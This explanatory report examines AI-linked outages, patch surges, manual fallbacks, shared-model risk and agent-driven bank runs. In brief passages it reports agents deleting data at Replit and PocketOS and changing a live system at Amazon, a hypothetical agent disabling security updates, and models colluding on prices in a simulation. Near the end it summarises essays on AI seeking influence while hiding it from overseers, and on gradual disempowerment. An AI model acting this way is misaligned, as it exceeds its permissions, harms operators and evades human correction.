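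CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI helped find two serious flaws in PHP, known together as PHP2Shell. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take the affected systems offline. Clayton placed the PHP update "about 10 days" before the outage, but the agencies issued their warning 27 days before it. He may have meant a later update. The difference matters a little because four weeks would have left more time for testing.

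### Did AI cause the outages?

By mid-November there was a theory that the outages had a common cause. In this theory, AI models were finding security vulnerabilities faster than organisations could test the fixes. Because attackers have similar models, organisations were rushing to install untested patches, and some of the patches broke things.

Companies are under pressure to fix more software flaws. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a count by the security company Qualys that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

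On 18 November a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA failure and the "banking outages". The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with closed briefings, reported that bank chiefs and NSA officials had told Congress the same. A congressional source said that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

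However, those claims came out before the fullest official accounts. The newspaper's report covered the week's failures as a whole, including the cancelled flights and Microsoft's services. In its report on 20 November, Microsoft blamed a change from July, which it had released over several weeks rather than as a rushed patch. It also ruled out AI tools as a cause. Lamanna's statement doesn't explain what the July change was meant to fix, so a flaw found by AI could have prompted it. On 1 December, Bedford blamed a router installation.

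On the same day that Warner's office commented, Clayton told a House committee that there was no indication the outages were related. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* quotes him repeating this when a congressman asked whether so many failures were a coincidence. This is consistent with what he had said about PHP, because one patch can bring down the NSA's network while a router separately brings down air traffic control. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, likewise called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident", although an anonymous source said the OCC still planned to examine it closely.

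The theory fits the NSA well, since Clayton himself made the link. It is plausible for JPMorgan, but it rests on a senator's office and unnamed sources, and the bank has not confirmed it. The evidence is against it for air traffic control, and little evidence supports it for Microsoft. Nobody has shown in any of the four cases that AI wrote the faulty code or that an agent released it.

### Patching fast or testing fully

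Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk of an outage but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs a bank $2 million, and five days of testing would cut that chance to 1%. Testing would then save the bank an average of $80,000 in outage losses. Suppose also that a successful attack would cost $50 million. If attackers are already using the flaw and have a 1% chance of getting in each day, a five-day delay costs $2.5 million on average, so the bank should patch immediately. If the daily chance is one in 10,000, the delay costs $25,000 on average, so the bank should test first. The average losses from patching immediately and testing first are equal when the daily chance of a successful attack is about one in 3,000.

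Most flaws may be closer to the safer end. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck told Khaleej Times that of the 100,000 vulnerabilities made public in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. But many attacks go unnoticed, and quick patching may have prevented others. AI also makes past exploitation rates a weaker guide, since a model that helps a defender find a flaw may help an attacker exploit it.

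Installing many patches together adds risk. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something, a batch of 200 has an 18% chance. If something breaks, engineers have to work out which patch caused it, and removing the whole batch would reopen every weakness it had closed. Forlini quotes Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, who says the person approving an AI-recommended patch often can't see which other systems it touches.

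After the outage, Microsoft set a goal of getting urgent fixes from detection to safe worldwide release within an hour, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*. One recent urgent fix had taken five or six days. An hour still leaves time to release a fix in stages, starting with a short trial, which would catch most faults as obvious as CrowdStrike's. If 10,000 requests an hour go to a trial group for 20 minutes, a fault that breaks one request in 100 would cause about 33 failures, but one that breaks one request in 10,000 has only a 28% chance of appearing.

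If even an hour's trial is too risky, an organisation can follow the October warning and take the vulnerable system offline while it tests the patch. That makes sense for a staff website, but a bank that did this to its payment system would cause an outage itself. The bank may instead be able to block outside access to the vulnerable part and keep the rest running.

Longer testing helps only if it covers the right conditions. Microsoft's July change had been in production for more than three months, and another month at normal load would probably not have revealed the fault. A few hours of heavy traffic on its newest servers might have exposed it.

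## Keeping essential services running when AI fails

Careful testing and staged releases make failures rarer, but essential services must also be able to cope when one happens. A payment system, hospital or benefits office can fail by stopping, as several services did in November 2026, or by continuing to run while making wrong decisions. People usually notice a stoppage within minutes, but wrong decisions can continue for years.

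### Which decisions AI takes now

To plan for either kind of failure, an operator has to know exactly which decisions the AI makes and what people still do. In Swedish breast screening, for example, two radiologists normally read every woman's scan. In the MASAI trial, which covered about 106,000 women, an AI system gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Radiologists still decided whom to call back, so the AI mainly decided how many radiologists read each scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI.

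If that AI stopped working, a hospital could go back to two readers for every scan, but its radiologists would have to do nearly 80% more readings than before the failure (1 ÷ 0.56 is about 1.79). A hospital that had used the savings to employ fewer radiologists could not keep that up for long.

Some lenders have delegated more. Upstart, a US company, uses a machine-learning model to assess loan applicants for banks and credit unions. It reported in 2025 that its software handled more than 90% of its loans from application to payment with no employee involved. In 2019, it told the US consumer-finance regulator that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart made that comparison itself, and the figures don't show how many borrowers repaid.

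In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Staff investigate the flagged requests and make the decision, but the model influences who has to wait during an investigation. The department's analysis in February 2024, which the *Guardian* reported that December, found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The published version did not show how large the differences were.

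Power plants and waterworks seem to use language models mostly for office work. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote, covers the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. It describes predictive models that look for early signs of a fault in the plant, and language models that typically help with business work, sometimes using data exported from the plant. These are examples, and the agencies did not count how many plants use either kind of model.

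### When the service stops

A fallback plan must specify how long the service may be down, who can run it by hand and how often they practise. Suppose a benefits office receives 200 claims each working day and an AI system decides them all. The office has kept ten clerks who can each decide four claims a day, so if the AI stops, 160 claims a day go undecided. The office might tolerate that for a week if the clerks start with the 30 or so claimants each day who are about to miss their rent. If they take claims in order of arrival, some of those people will miss their rent within days. If the AI normally picks out the urgent claims, the clerks need another way to find them.

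Simpler software is sometimes a better fallback than people. Clerks can't judge thousands of card payments a minute, but if a bank's fraud model fails, a simple program could approve payments under $100 at shops where the customer has paid before and decline the rest. The bank would lose more to fraud for a few hours and turn away some honest customers, but most people could still buy food.

The fallback also has to work without whatever has failed. If the emergency instructions and the clerks' phone numbers are in the office's email, staff can't read them during an email outage. A second AI supplier helps only if it doesn't depend on the first one's model or data centre.

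An AI service can also stop because the customer has used up its allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers use to meter usage. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* summarises advice from CISA and four allied agencies, which warn that attackers can use up an organisation's allowance on purpose, for example by flooding its public chatbot with questions. The agencies suggest reserving capacity for the most important work, spreading work across several suppliers and, for critical infrastructure, keeping manual fallbacks ready. Reserved capacity costs extra, but without it a busy chatbot could use up the tokens an office needs to decide claims.

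Rehearsals have to be frequent enough to keep up with staff turnover. If a fifth of the clerks leave and are replaced each year and the office rehearses every two years, about 36% of its clerks will never have taken part just before the next rehearsal. With a rehearsal every six months, the share falls to about 11%. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's banking supervisor, suggests that banks identify which critical operations depend on AI, test what happens when it fails and set up manual fallbacks. It lets the banks decide how often to run those tests.

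### Why people lose the skill they need

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a fallback that relies on people can get weaker as the automation improves. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, and the skills needed to take over fade without use. An operator who controls a process by hand learns how it will respond, but after months of only watching, she may correct it too late and then too much. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

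The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so they still know how. Their successors never learn, so manual control may seem a reliable fallback until the first group retires. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator, although nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

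There is now some evidence of this among doctors who use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after.

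All 19 doctors were experienced, so a drop of a fifth in their detection rate that quickly would be alarming. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The clinics also did about 74% more examinations in the second period, counting those done with AI, so tiredness could explain part of the difference.

A randomised experiment supports Bainbridge's point about successors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show whether the gap lasts.

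Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. But without the automation, many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out the next step. The clerks might likewise remember how to complete the forms but struggle to judge an unusual claim, so a rehearsal should include difficult claims.

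### When the service keeps running and decides wrongly

Two benefit systems from the 2010s show how long wrong decisions can continue. Both were older software that followed written rules, without language models.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimant an online questionnaire if the two disagreed. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud with no employee involved. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a claimant accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

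The system decided cases alone until August 2015. *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (Wykstra, 2020) reports the results of a later state review. Of 40,195 findings that the system made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff took some part. That makes about 44,000 wrong findings in less than two years. The staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the two rates don't measure exactly how much they helped, but their involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable.

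Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many did not learn of the accusation in time. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, and the agency sent letters to old addresses. Those who did receive a letter often couldn't tell what they were accused of. The system kept applying the same rule to everyone else even after a person won an appeal.

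Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. If those figures seemed to disagree with the income a person had reported, and the person did not supply old payslips, the system could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from that.

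Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. It bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

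When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. Members of the appeals tribunal had been ruling since early 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public. The department treated each defeat as a single case and kept the scheme running. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

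Australia's department therefore had the information it needed long before it stopped the system. For this kind of failure, the delay that matters lasts until someone with the power to stop the system does so.

Appeal statistics can also hide a high error rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 fraud findings and 850 are wrong, but only 50 people appeal and 45 of them win. A manager who divides 45 by 1,000 sees that appeals overturned just 4.5% of findings and may think the system is over 95% accurate. If she had 30 randomly chosen findings investigated instead, about 25 would be wrong. She should also decide beforehand at what error rate she will suspend the system, and try another way of contacting claimants who don't respond.

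A language model might have avoided Robodebt's mistake, since it could read a payslip and notice that a job had ended. But anyone who knew Robodebt's averaging rule could work out why the rule was wrong, whereas a language model's explanation for refusing a claim may not describe the actual cause. Claimants and judges could therefore find it harder to establish that thousands of refusals share one fault.

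### What governments ask of operators

CISA and its partners advise operators of physical systems to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They also advise that staff learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose their manual skills, though they cite no measurements.

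They also ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a generator develops a fault on one day in 1,000, and a model catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other days, staff will get about 20 false alarms for each real alarm and may well ignore the real one.

Under the guidance, operators should define safe operation and set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The right fail-safe state depends on the service. A generator might shut down, but a benefits office should probably keep paying existing claimants and stop collecting disputed debts.

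Vendors increasingly build AI into equipment, and operators may not know it is there. The agencies tell operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their products' AI features, identify where the models are hosted and report any sign that the AI can give bad advice. Operators should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and should control when its AI features can be disabled. A small water company may have little power to insist on any of this, and the guidance is voluntary.

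Advice on agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that decides benefit claims. It also says that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. It says an agent should by default stop and ask when it is uncertain, and the organisation should be able to return it to an earlier version. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

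Australia's own standard for government bodies is looser. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* suggests arrangements in which agents run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. Bainbridge thought people did this kind of monitoring badly, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

In October 2026 three US agencies published practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause, mainly for organisations that train or test the agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include drills and ways to halt an agent quickly. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. A failure like Robodebt's would not count, because the system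 did what its operator had told it to do. An organisation that watches only for control incidents would miss it.

### Switching the AI off for a day

An operator can find out how much it depends on AI by switching it off for one working day and recording what stops. A benefits office, for example, should first list every service it believes uses AI, then revoke the AI systems' credentials. Asking staff not to use AI would miss any that runs unseen inside a supplier's product. The office should also name one person who can end the test early. Where a full switch-off could injure someone, the operator can start with one clinic or a simulated plant, with extra staff on duty. The first test can be on a quiet day, but a later one should be on a busy day.

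The table shows what the office might record. The results are invented.

| Work | With the AI off | What the office needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims | Ten clerks decide 26, not the planned 40 | More practice or more clerks |
| Finding urgent claims | Nobody can search for rent arrears | A question on the claim form |
| Checking identity documents | Stops completely | The supplier's contract, which never mentioned AI |
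| Answering the phone | The wait rises from 4 minutes to 50 | Extra staff and a recorded message |
| Paying approved claims | Continues as normal | Nothing |

The office should also record how long it took to notice each problem, how many mistakes the clerks made and how long the backlog took to clear. In this case, 174 claims wait at least an extra day, so clerks should take any urgent ones first to limit the harm to claimants. A one-day test won't cover work that happens only at the end of the month.

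The same test can help reveal wrong decisions. The next day, the office can run the clerks' 26 claims through the AI and check the two sets of answers as it did before the handover. Twenty-six claims are too few to measure an error rate. If the office repeats the test every month, it will have 312 comparisons after a year, and clerks who took part each time will have had 12 days of practice deciding claims by hand.

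## Judging how large a failure could become

During an outage at Microsoft in November 2026, three Indian airlines that relied on the company's email had trouble receiving or answering passengers' queries, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. Delegating work to AI could increase the number or size of failures that affect many firms at once. Many firms may rely on one model, models may write the same flaw into many programs, agents may react to one another, and firms may lose the ability to do the work themselves.

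### Has AI-written code caused a large outage?

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly traced a large outage to AI-written code. The best-known AI incidents had other causes. Agents deleted data at Replit and PocketOS, and Amazon's Kiro agent changed a live system. A senior Amazon employee called the resulting outage "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

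AI-written code has caused at least one well-known leak. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said that he didn't write a line of its code. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to outsiders, exposing about 1.5 million access tokens.

It is less clear whether AI contributed to the Microsoft outage. Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that the company ruled out AI agents, but that doesn't establish whether a person or AI wrote the faulty fix in July. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, goes further than Microsoft did by taking the denial to cover AI-written code as well. AI was already writing up to about 30% of Microsoft's code in April 2025, so it could have written the fix, but no published evidence shows that it did.

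The lack of a proven case means less if companies seldom reveal whether AI wrote faulty code. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 19 significant outages in 2026 at Cloudflare and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If each had a 30% chance of starting with AI-written code, and companies revealed the code's origin in one outage out of ten, the chance of hearing about no such case would be 0.97^19, or about 56%. If companies always revealed the origin, the chance would be 0.7^19, or about 0.1%. In practice, companies seldom reveal it. Some don't record it, and several of the largest also sell AI coding tools.

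Surveys suggest that smaller incidents are common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders told Undo about an AI-linked incident in the previous six months. But "linked" could include bad advice from AI, as in Amazon's case, and the figure doesn't measure how large the incidents were.

### Many firms that rely on one model

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure each year. On average, one firm has such a failure each year, whether or not the causes are shared. The table compares three cases. In the mixed case, each firm has a 0.9% risk of its own and a 0.1% risk from a supplier that all 100 use.

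| Cause of failure | Average failures a year | Chance of a year with none | Chance that ten or more firms fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | About 1 in 13 million |
| Mixed | About 1 | 40% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fully shared | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

Moving only a tenth of the risk to a shared supplier makes a mass failure about 13,000 times more likely. A firm that looks only at its own 1% risk would notice no difference. Its customers would, because they can switch to another bank when one fails but not when 100 fail together. The engineers who could help with repairs would also be needed at all the affected banks at once.

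Firms may have good reasons to choose the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied firms that hire from the same pool of candidates, using either their own judgement or a more accurate algorithm that their rivals can also use. They proved that each firm can gain by switching to the algorithm, yet all of them can end up with worse hires, even if the algorithm never breaks down.

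In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one bad, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiters rank the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 60% of the time. The algorithm never ranks him first, but ranks him second 48% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
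|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 22% | 25% |
| The algorithm | 9.6% | 24% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether or not its rival uses it. But if both switch, each firm's risk rises from 22% to 24%, because the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice instead of a fresh opinion from its own recruiters. The loss here is small, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's result concerns the quality of decisions rather than outages. Still, it shows that firms acting sensibly on their own won't necessarily preserve variety.

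AI suppliers have already had outages that affected all their customers at once. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed monitoring software that overloaded the system controlling its servers, and all its services failed or slowed for more than four hours. Having two suppliers doesn't always help, because both can depend on the same company. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. An outage at Amazon's cloud in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and affected more than 3,500 companies, according to TechRadar's *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*.

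A shared model can also keep running while its answers get worse. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic took weeks to find and correct them all, partly because its tests missed the problems users were reporting. A firm that used Claude to judge refund requests could have made more mistakes during those weeks without changing anything itself.

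Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, they would match by chance 33% of the time.

A firm can reduce this risk by keeping a fallback that needs no AI, and by testing a new version of a model before switching to it. Suppliers can release new versions in stages. Only a regulator can easily see how many banks depend on the same supplier. For this reason, the EU's financial supervisors placed 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under direct oversight in November 2025.

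### The same flaw in many programs

Unrelated companies that ask a model for the same kind of program may receive the same mistake. In 2025 an engineer at Replit scanned 1,645 web applications made with Lovable, a rival tool that builds software from descriptions. In 170 of them, about one in ten, outsiders could read private data because the database lacked proper access rules. Moltbook's leak a year later had a similar cause.

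Programmers spread flaws by copying code before they had AI. Felix Fischer and colleagues (2017) examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Nearly all of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet from the site. AI could spread flaws faster and make them harder to trace. If a shared library has a fault, its maintainers can publish one correction and companies can search their systems for the library's name. If a model writes the same fault into 1,000 programs, the code may differ each time, and every owner has to find and repair it separately.

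Attackers can exploit some of these shared mistakes. Programmers save work by installing packages of ready-made code from public registries, where anyone can register an unused name. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it. The next programmer or agent that follows the model's advice then installs that code.

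For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. About 20% of the packages used in that code did not exist, and these had more than 205,000 different invented names. On average, commercial models invented about 5% of the packages they used, and open models about 22%. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess which package names to register.

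Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested whether people would install a software package whose name AI models had invented. He uploaded an empty, harmless package under one such name. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and he found that the Chinese company Alibaba recommended it in installation instructions.

Both tests used models that are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer package names. Agents can check whether a package exists before installing it, but that check fails once an attacker has registered the name. A company is safer if its systems install only packages from an approved list, or refuse any package less than a few weeks old.

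A shared flaw causes many failures at once only if something triggers it everywhere at the same time. If 1,000 shops have the 29 February refund fault, all of them will get refunds wrong on the same few days. An attacker could produce the same effect by searching the internet for every program with a known weakness, or by writing a malicious package that does nothing until a chosen date. Without such a trigger, the failures would be spread over months and much easier to handle.

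### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also cause a failure when each does exactly what its owner wants. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described how this could happen to a bank in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer, but an agent could move their money as soon as it detected a better interest rate or a sign of trouble. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, a bank run could take only minutes, leaving banks and regulators too little time to respond, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

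Suppose a bank holds $100 billion in deposits and can pay out $20 billion in a day. AI agents manage $40 billion of the deposits, and all of them are set to withdraw that money once the day's withdrawals reach $3 billion. A rumour leads other customers to take out $4 billion. The agents then withdraw their $40 billion, and the bank faces $44 billion in withdrawals, more than twice what it can pay.

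If the agents' limits are instead spread evenly between $3 billion and $50 billion, every $1 billion that leaves beyond the first $3 billion triggers withdrawals of another $0.85 billion, which trigger $0.72 billion more, and so on. The outflow grows from $4 billion to about $9.7 billion and stops, and the bank survives. The agents control the same amount of money in both cases, so the outcomes differ because of how similar the agents' limits are.

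Barr was describing a possibility, and he was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve. He said large banks were already seeing agents try to act in customers' accounts without any way to verify that the customer had agreed, but he named no banks and gave no number of incidents. In the Fed's latest survey on financial stability, 87% of contacts named AI as a notable risk, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. That figure measures concern, much of it about cyberattacks and the debt behind AI investment.

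People can cause a very fast bank run without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion and asked to take out about $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Many customers were start-ups that knew the same investors and heard the same warnings, so they behaved rather like similar AI agents.

Financial markets provide evidence of programs reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then mostly recovered. US regulators later found that during 14 seconds of the fall, high-speed trading programs had traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely with one another, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

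A pause is harder to use at a bank, because some customers need their money that day to pay wages. The bank could limit the delay to large transfers that agents start. Deposit insurance already gives most households little reason to join a bank run. Barr called for strict authentication, technical limits on agents and the customer's explicit consent to each action. Requiring consent would slow a run, though customers may click through requests as readily as Claude Code's users did.

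Barr also warned that traders who use similar models might all react to the same news at once, and that self-learning programs might collude. In November 2025 he had already warned that AI systems might trade with one another in ways that increase volatility, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI*. The price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena shows that current models can collude in a simulation, but there is no comparable public evidence from real markets.

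### Losing the ability to take control back

A firm that gives work to AI can usually take it back at first, because the people who did it are still there. This gets harder as they leave and as the firm builds other work around the AI. The firm may get worse at fixing problems early in this process. Stokel-Walker reports that in a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, 93% of engineering leaders said an AI tool's false statement had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem. In the same survey, about 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it.

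Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 group chats during the November outage and still struggled to get a clear picture of the problem, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage raises questions*. Microsoft now plans to have AI agents help engineers analyse the state of its systems, which could shorten the next outage but would also make recovery depend partly on AI. Govind Rammurthy, who runs the security company eScan, said the problem in the outage was irreversibility rather than speed or scale, according to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*.

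Three essays by AI safety researchers extend this worry from single firms to society. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as actual safety. Institutions increasingly pursue the measures, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct the difference. In the second, some AI systems learn in training to seek influence, but behave well while people can still replace them. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster sets off a series of automation failures, and society depends too heavily on the systems to recover.

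In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch described a scenario called the "production web," in which companies first use AI to advise managers and later to replace them. The most automated companies make deals faster and grow, and they increasingly trade with one another. Nobody understands the whole network well enough to redirect it, and it eventually uses up resources that people need to live, even if no single AI system rebels.

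Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, companies and states will need people less, which weakens one source of people's influence. Voting and regulation may not make up for this, because wealthy AI-run businesses could also influence politics and culture.

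| Essay | What people lose | What it assumes about competition |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The ability to correct institutions that pursue the wrong measures, or to recover when automation fails | Those who use AI to pursue measurable goals gain on those who rely on slower human judgement |
| Critch | Control over a network of automated companies | Companies that remove people from decisions outgrow those that keep them, and nobody can stop the trend |
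| Kulveit and colleagues | The influence that comes from being needed | Companies and states that replace people gain on those that don't, across the economy, politics and culture |

These assumptions are plausible, but the evidence so far shows only a modest advantage. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised the number of software releases by 30%, and 79% of the leaders in Undo's survey said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Today's figures are a weak guide to more capable systems, and a larger advantage would make the essays' assumptions more realistic.

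The pressure from competition to cut backups also has limits. Suppose a payments company earns $100 million a year and spends $1 million on a team that could take over if its AI failed. A rival without such a team could charge 1% less. If most customers wouldn't switch for 1%, the company can afford to keep the team. If they would, a regulator could require every firm to have one, which would remove the rival's advantage, but only within that regulator's territory. Making firms liable for the damage when their AI fails would also reduce the rival's advantage.

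Customers and unions can also push firms to change course, and the reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are evidence that automation can be undone. But both firms found the problem within about two years and could still hire or keep the people they needed. Neither case shows what happens when an AI system does well for ten years and the last people who knew the work have retired. A benefits office also faces less pressure from the people it serves, since claimants can't take their claims elsewhere.

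Even without a rival, pressure inside a company can weaken its ability to take back control. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), a column by an adviser to technology executives, describes the same staff handling a surge of security fixes, their existing projects and demands for new AI projects, often with nobody deciding which comes first. Such a company could easily neglect to practise running a service by hand, because no executive's targets depend on it.

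### Forecasts of larger failures

Several people expect more outages, including a co-founder of APIContext, which monitors online services. In his TechRadar column, he predicts that AI-written code will cause more cloud failures because it looks right and passes tests, then breaks under unusual timing or load. Latent faults do work this way, but nobody has traced his main examples, outages from 2025, to AI-written code. His company also sells monitoring, which firms may want more if they fear outages.

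Woodruff accepts that no outage has been proven to come from AI-written code, and says that the November failures happened in systems that people had built and reviewed in the old way. He worries that companies already struggle to understand their systems and are now adding code to them faster than anyone can review it. The tracker he cites offers some support. It lists 19 outages in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. But the increase could also come from heavier use of cloud services or better recording of recent outages.

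In *A spate of outages*, Gary Marcus said the March 2026 reports about Amazon confirmed his earlier warning that AI-written code would be hard to maintain. Amazon's denial weakens that example. His other evidence, the SWE-CI benchmark, is stronger, although he acknowledges that newer systems do better on it.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the surge of security patches to peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying flaws, Forlini reports. Whether he is right depends on how many flaws new code adds. If a company has 10,000 flaws, fixes 500 a month and adds 100, it will clear them in 25 months, but if its AI agents add 500 a month, the total will stay at 10,000.

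The consultancy Gartner predicted in February 2026 that a badly configured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It reasoned that operators are connecting AI to physical equipment and that a small change in settings can have effects they don't foresee. Gartner gave no probability and had no record of similar shutdowns from which to calculate one.

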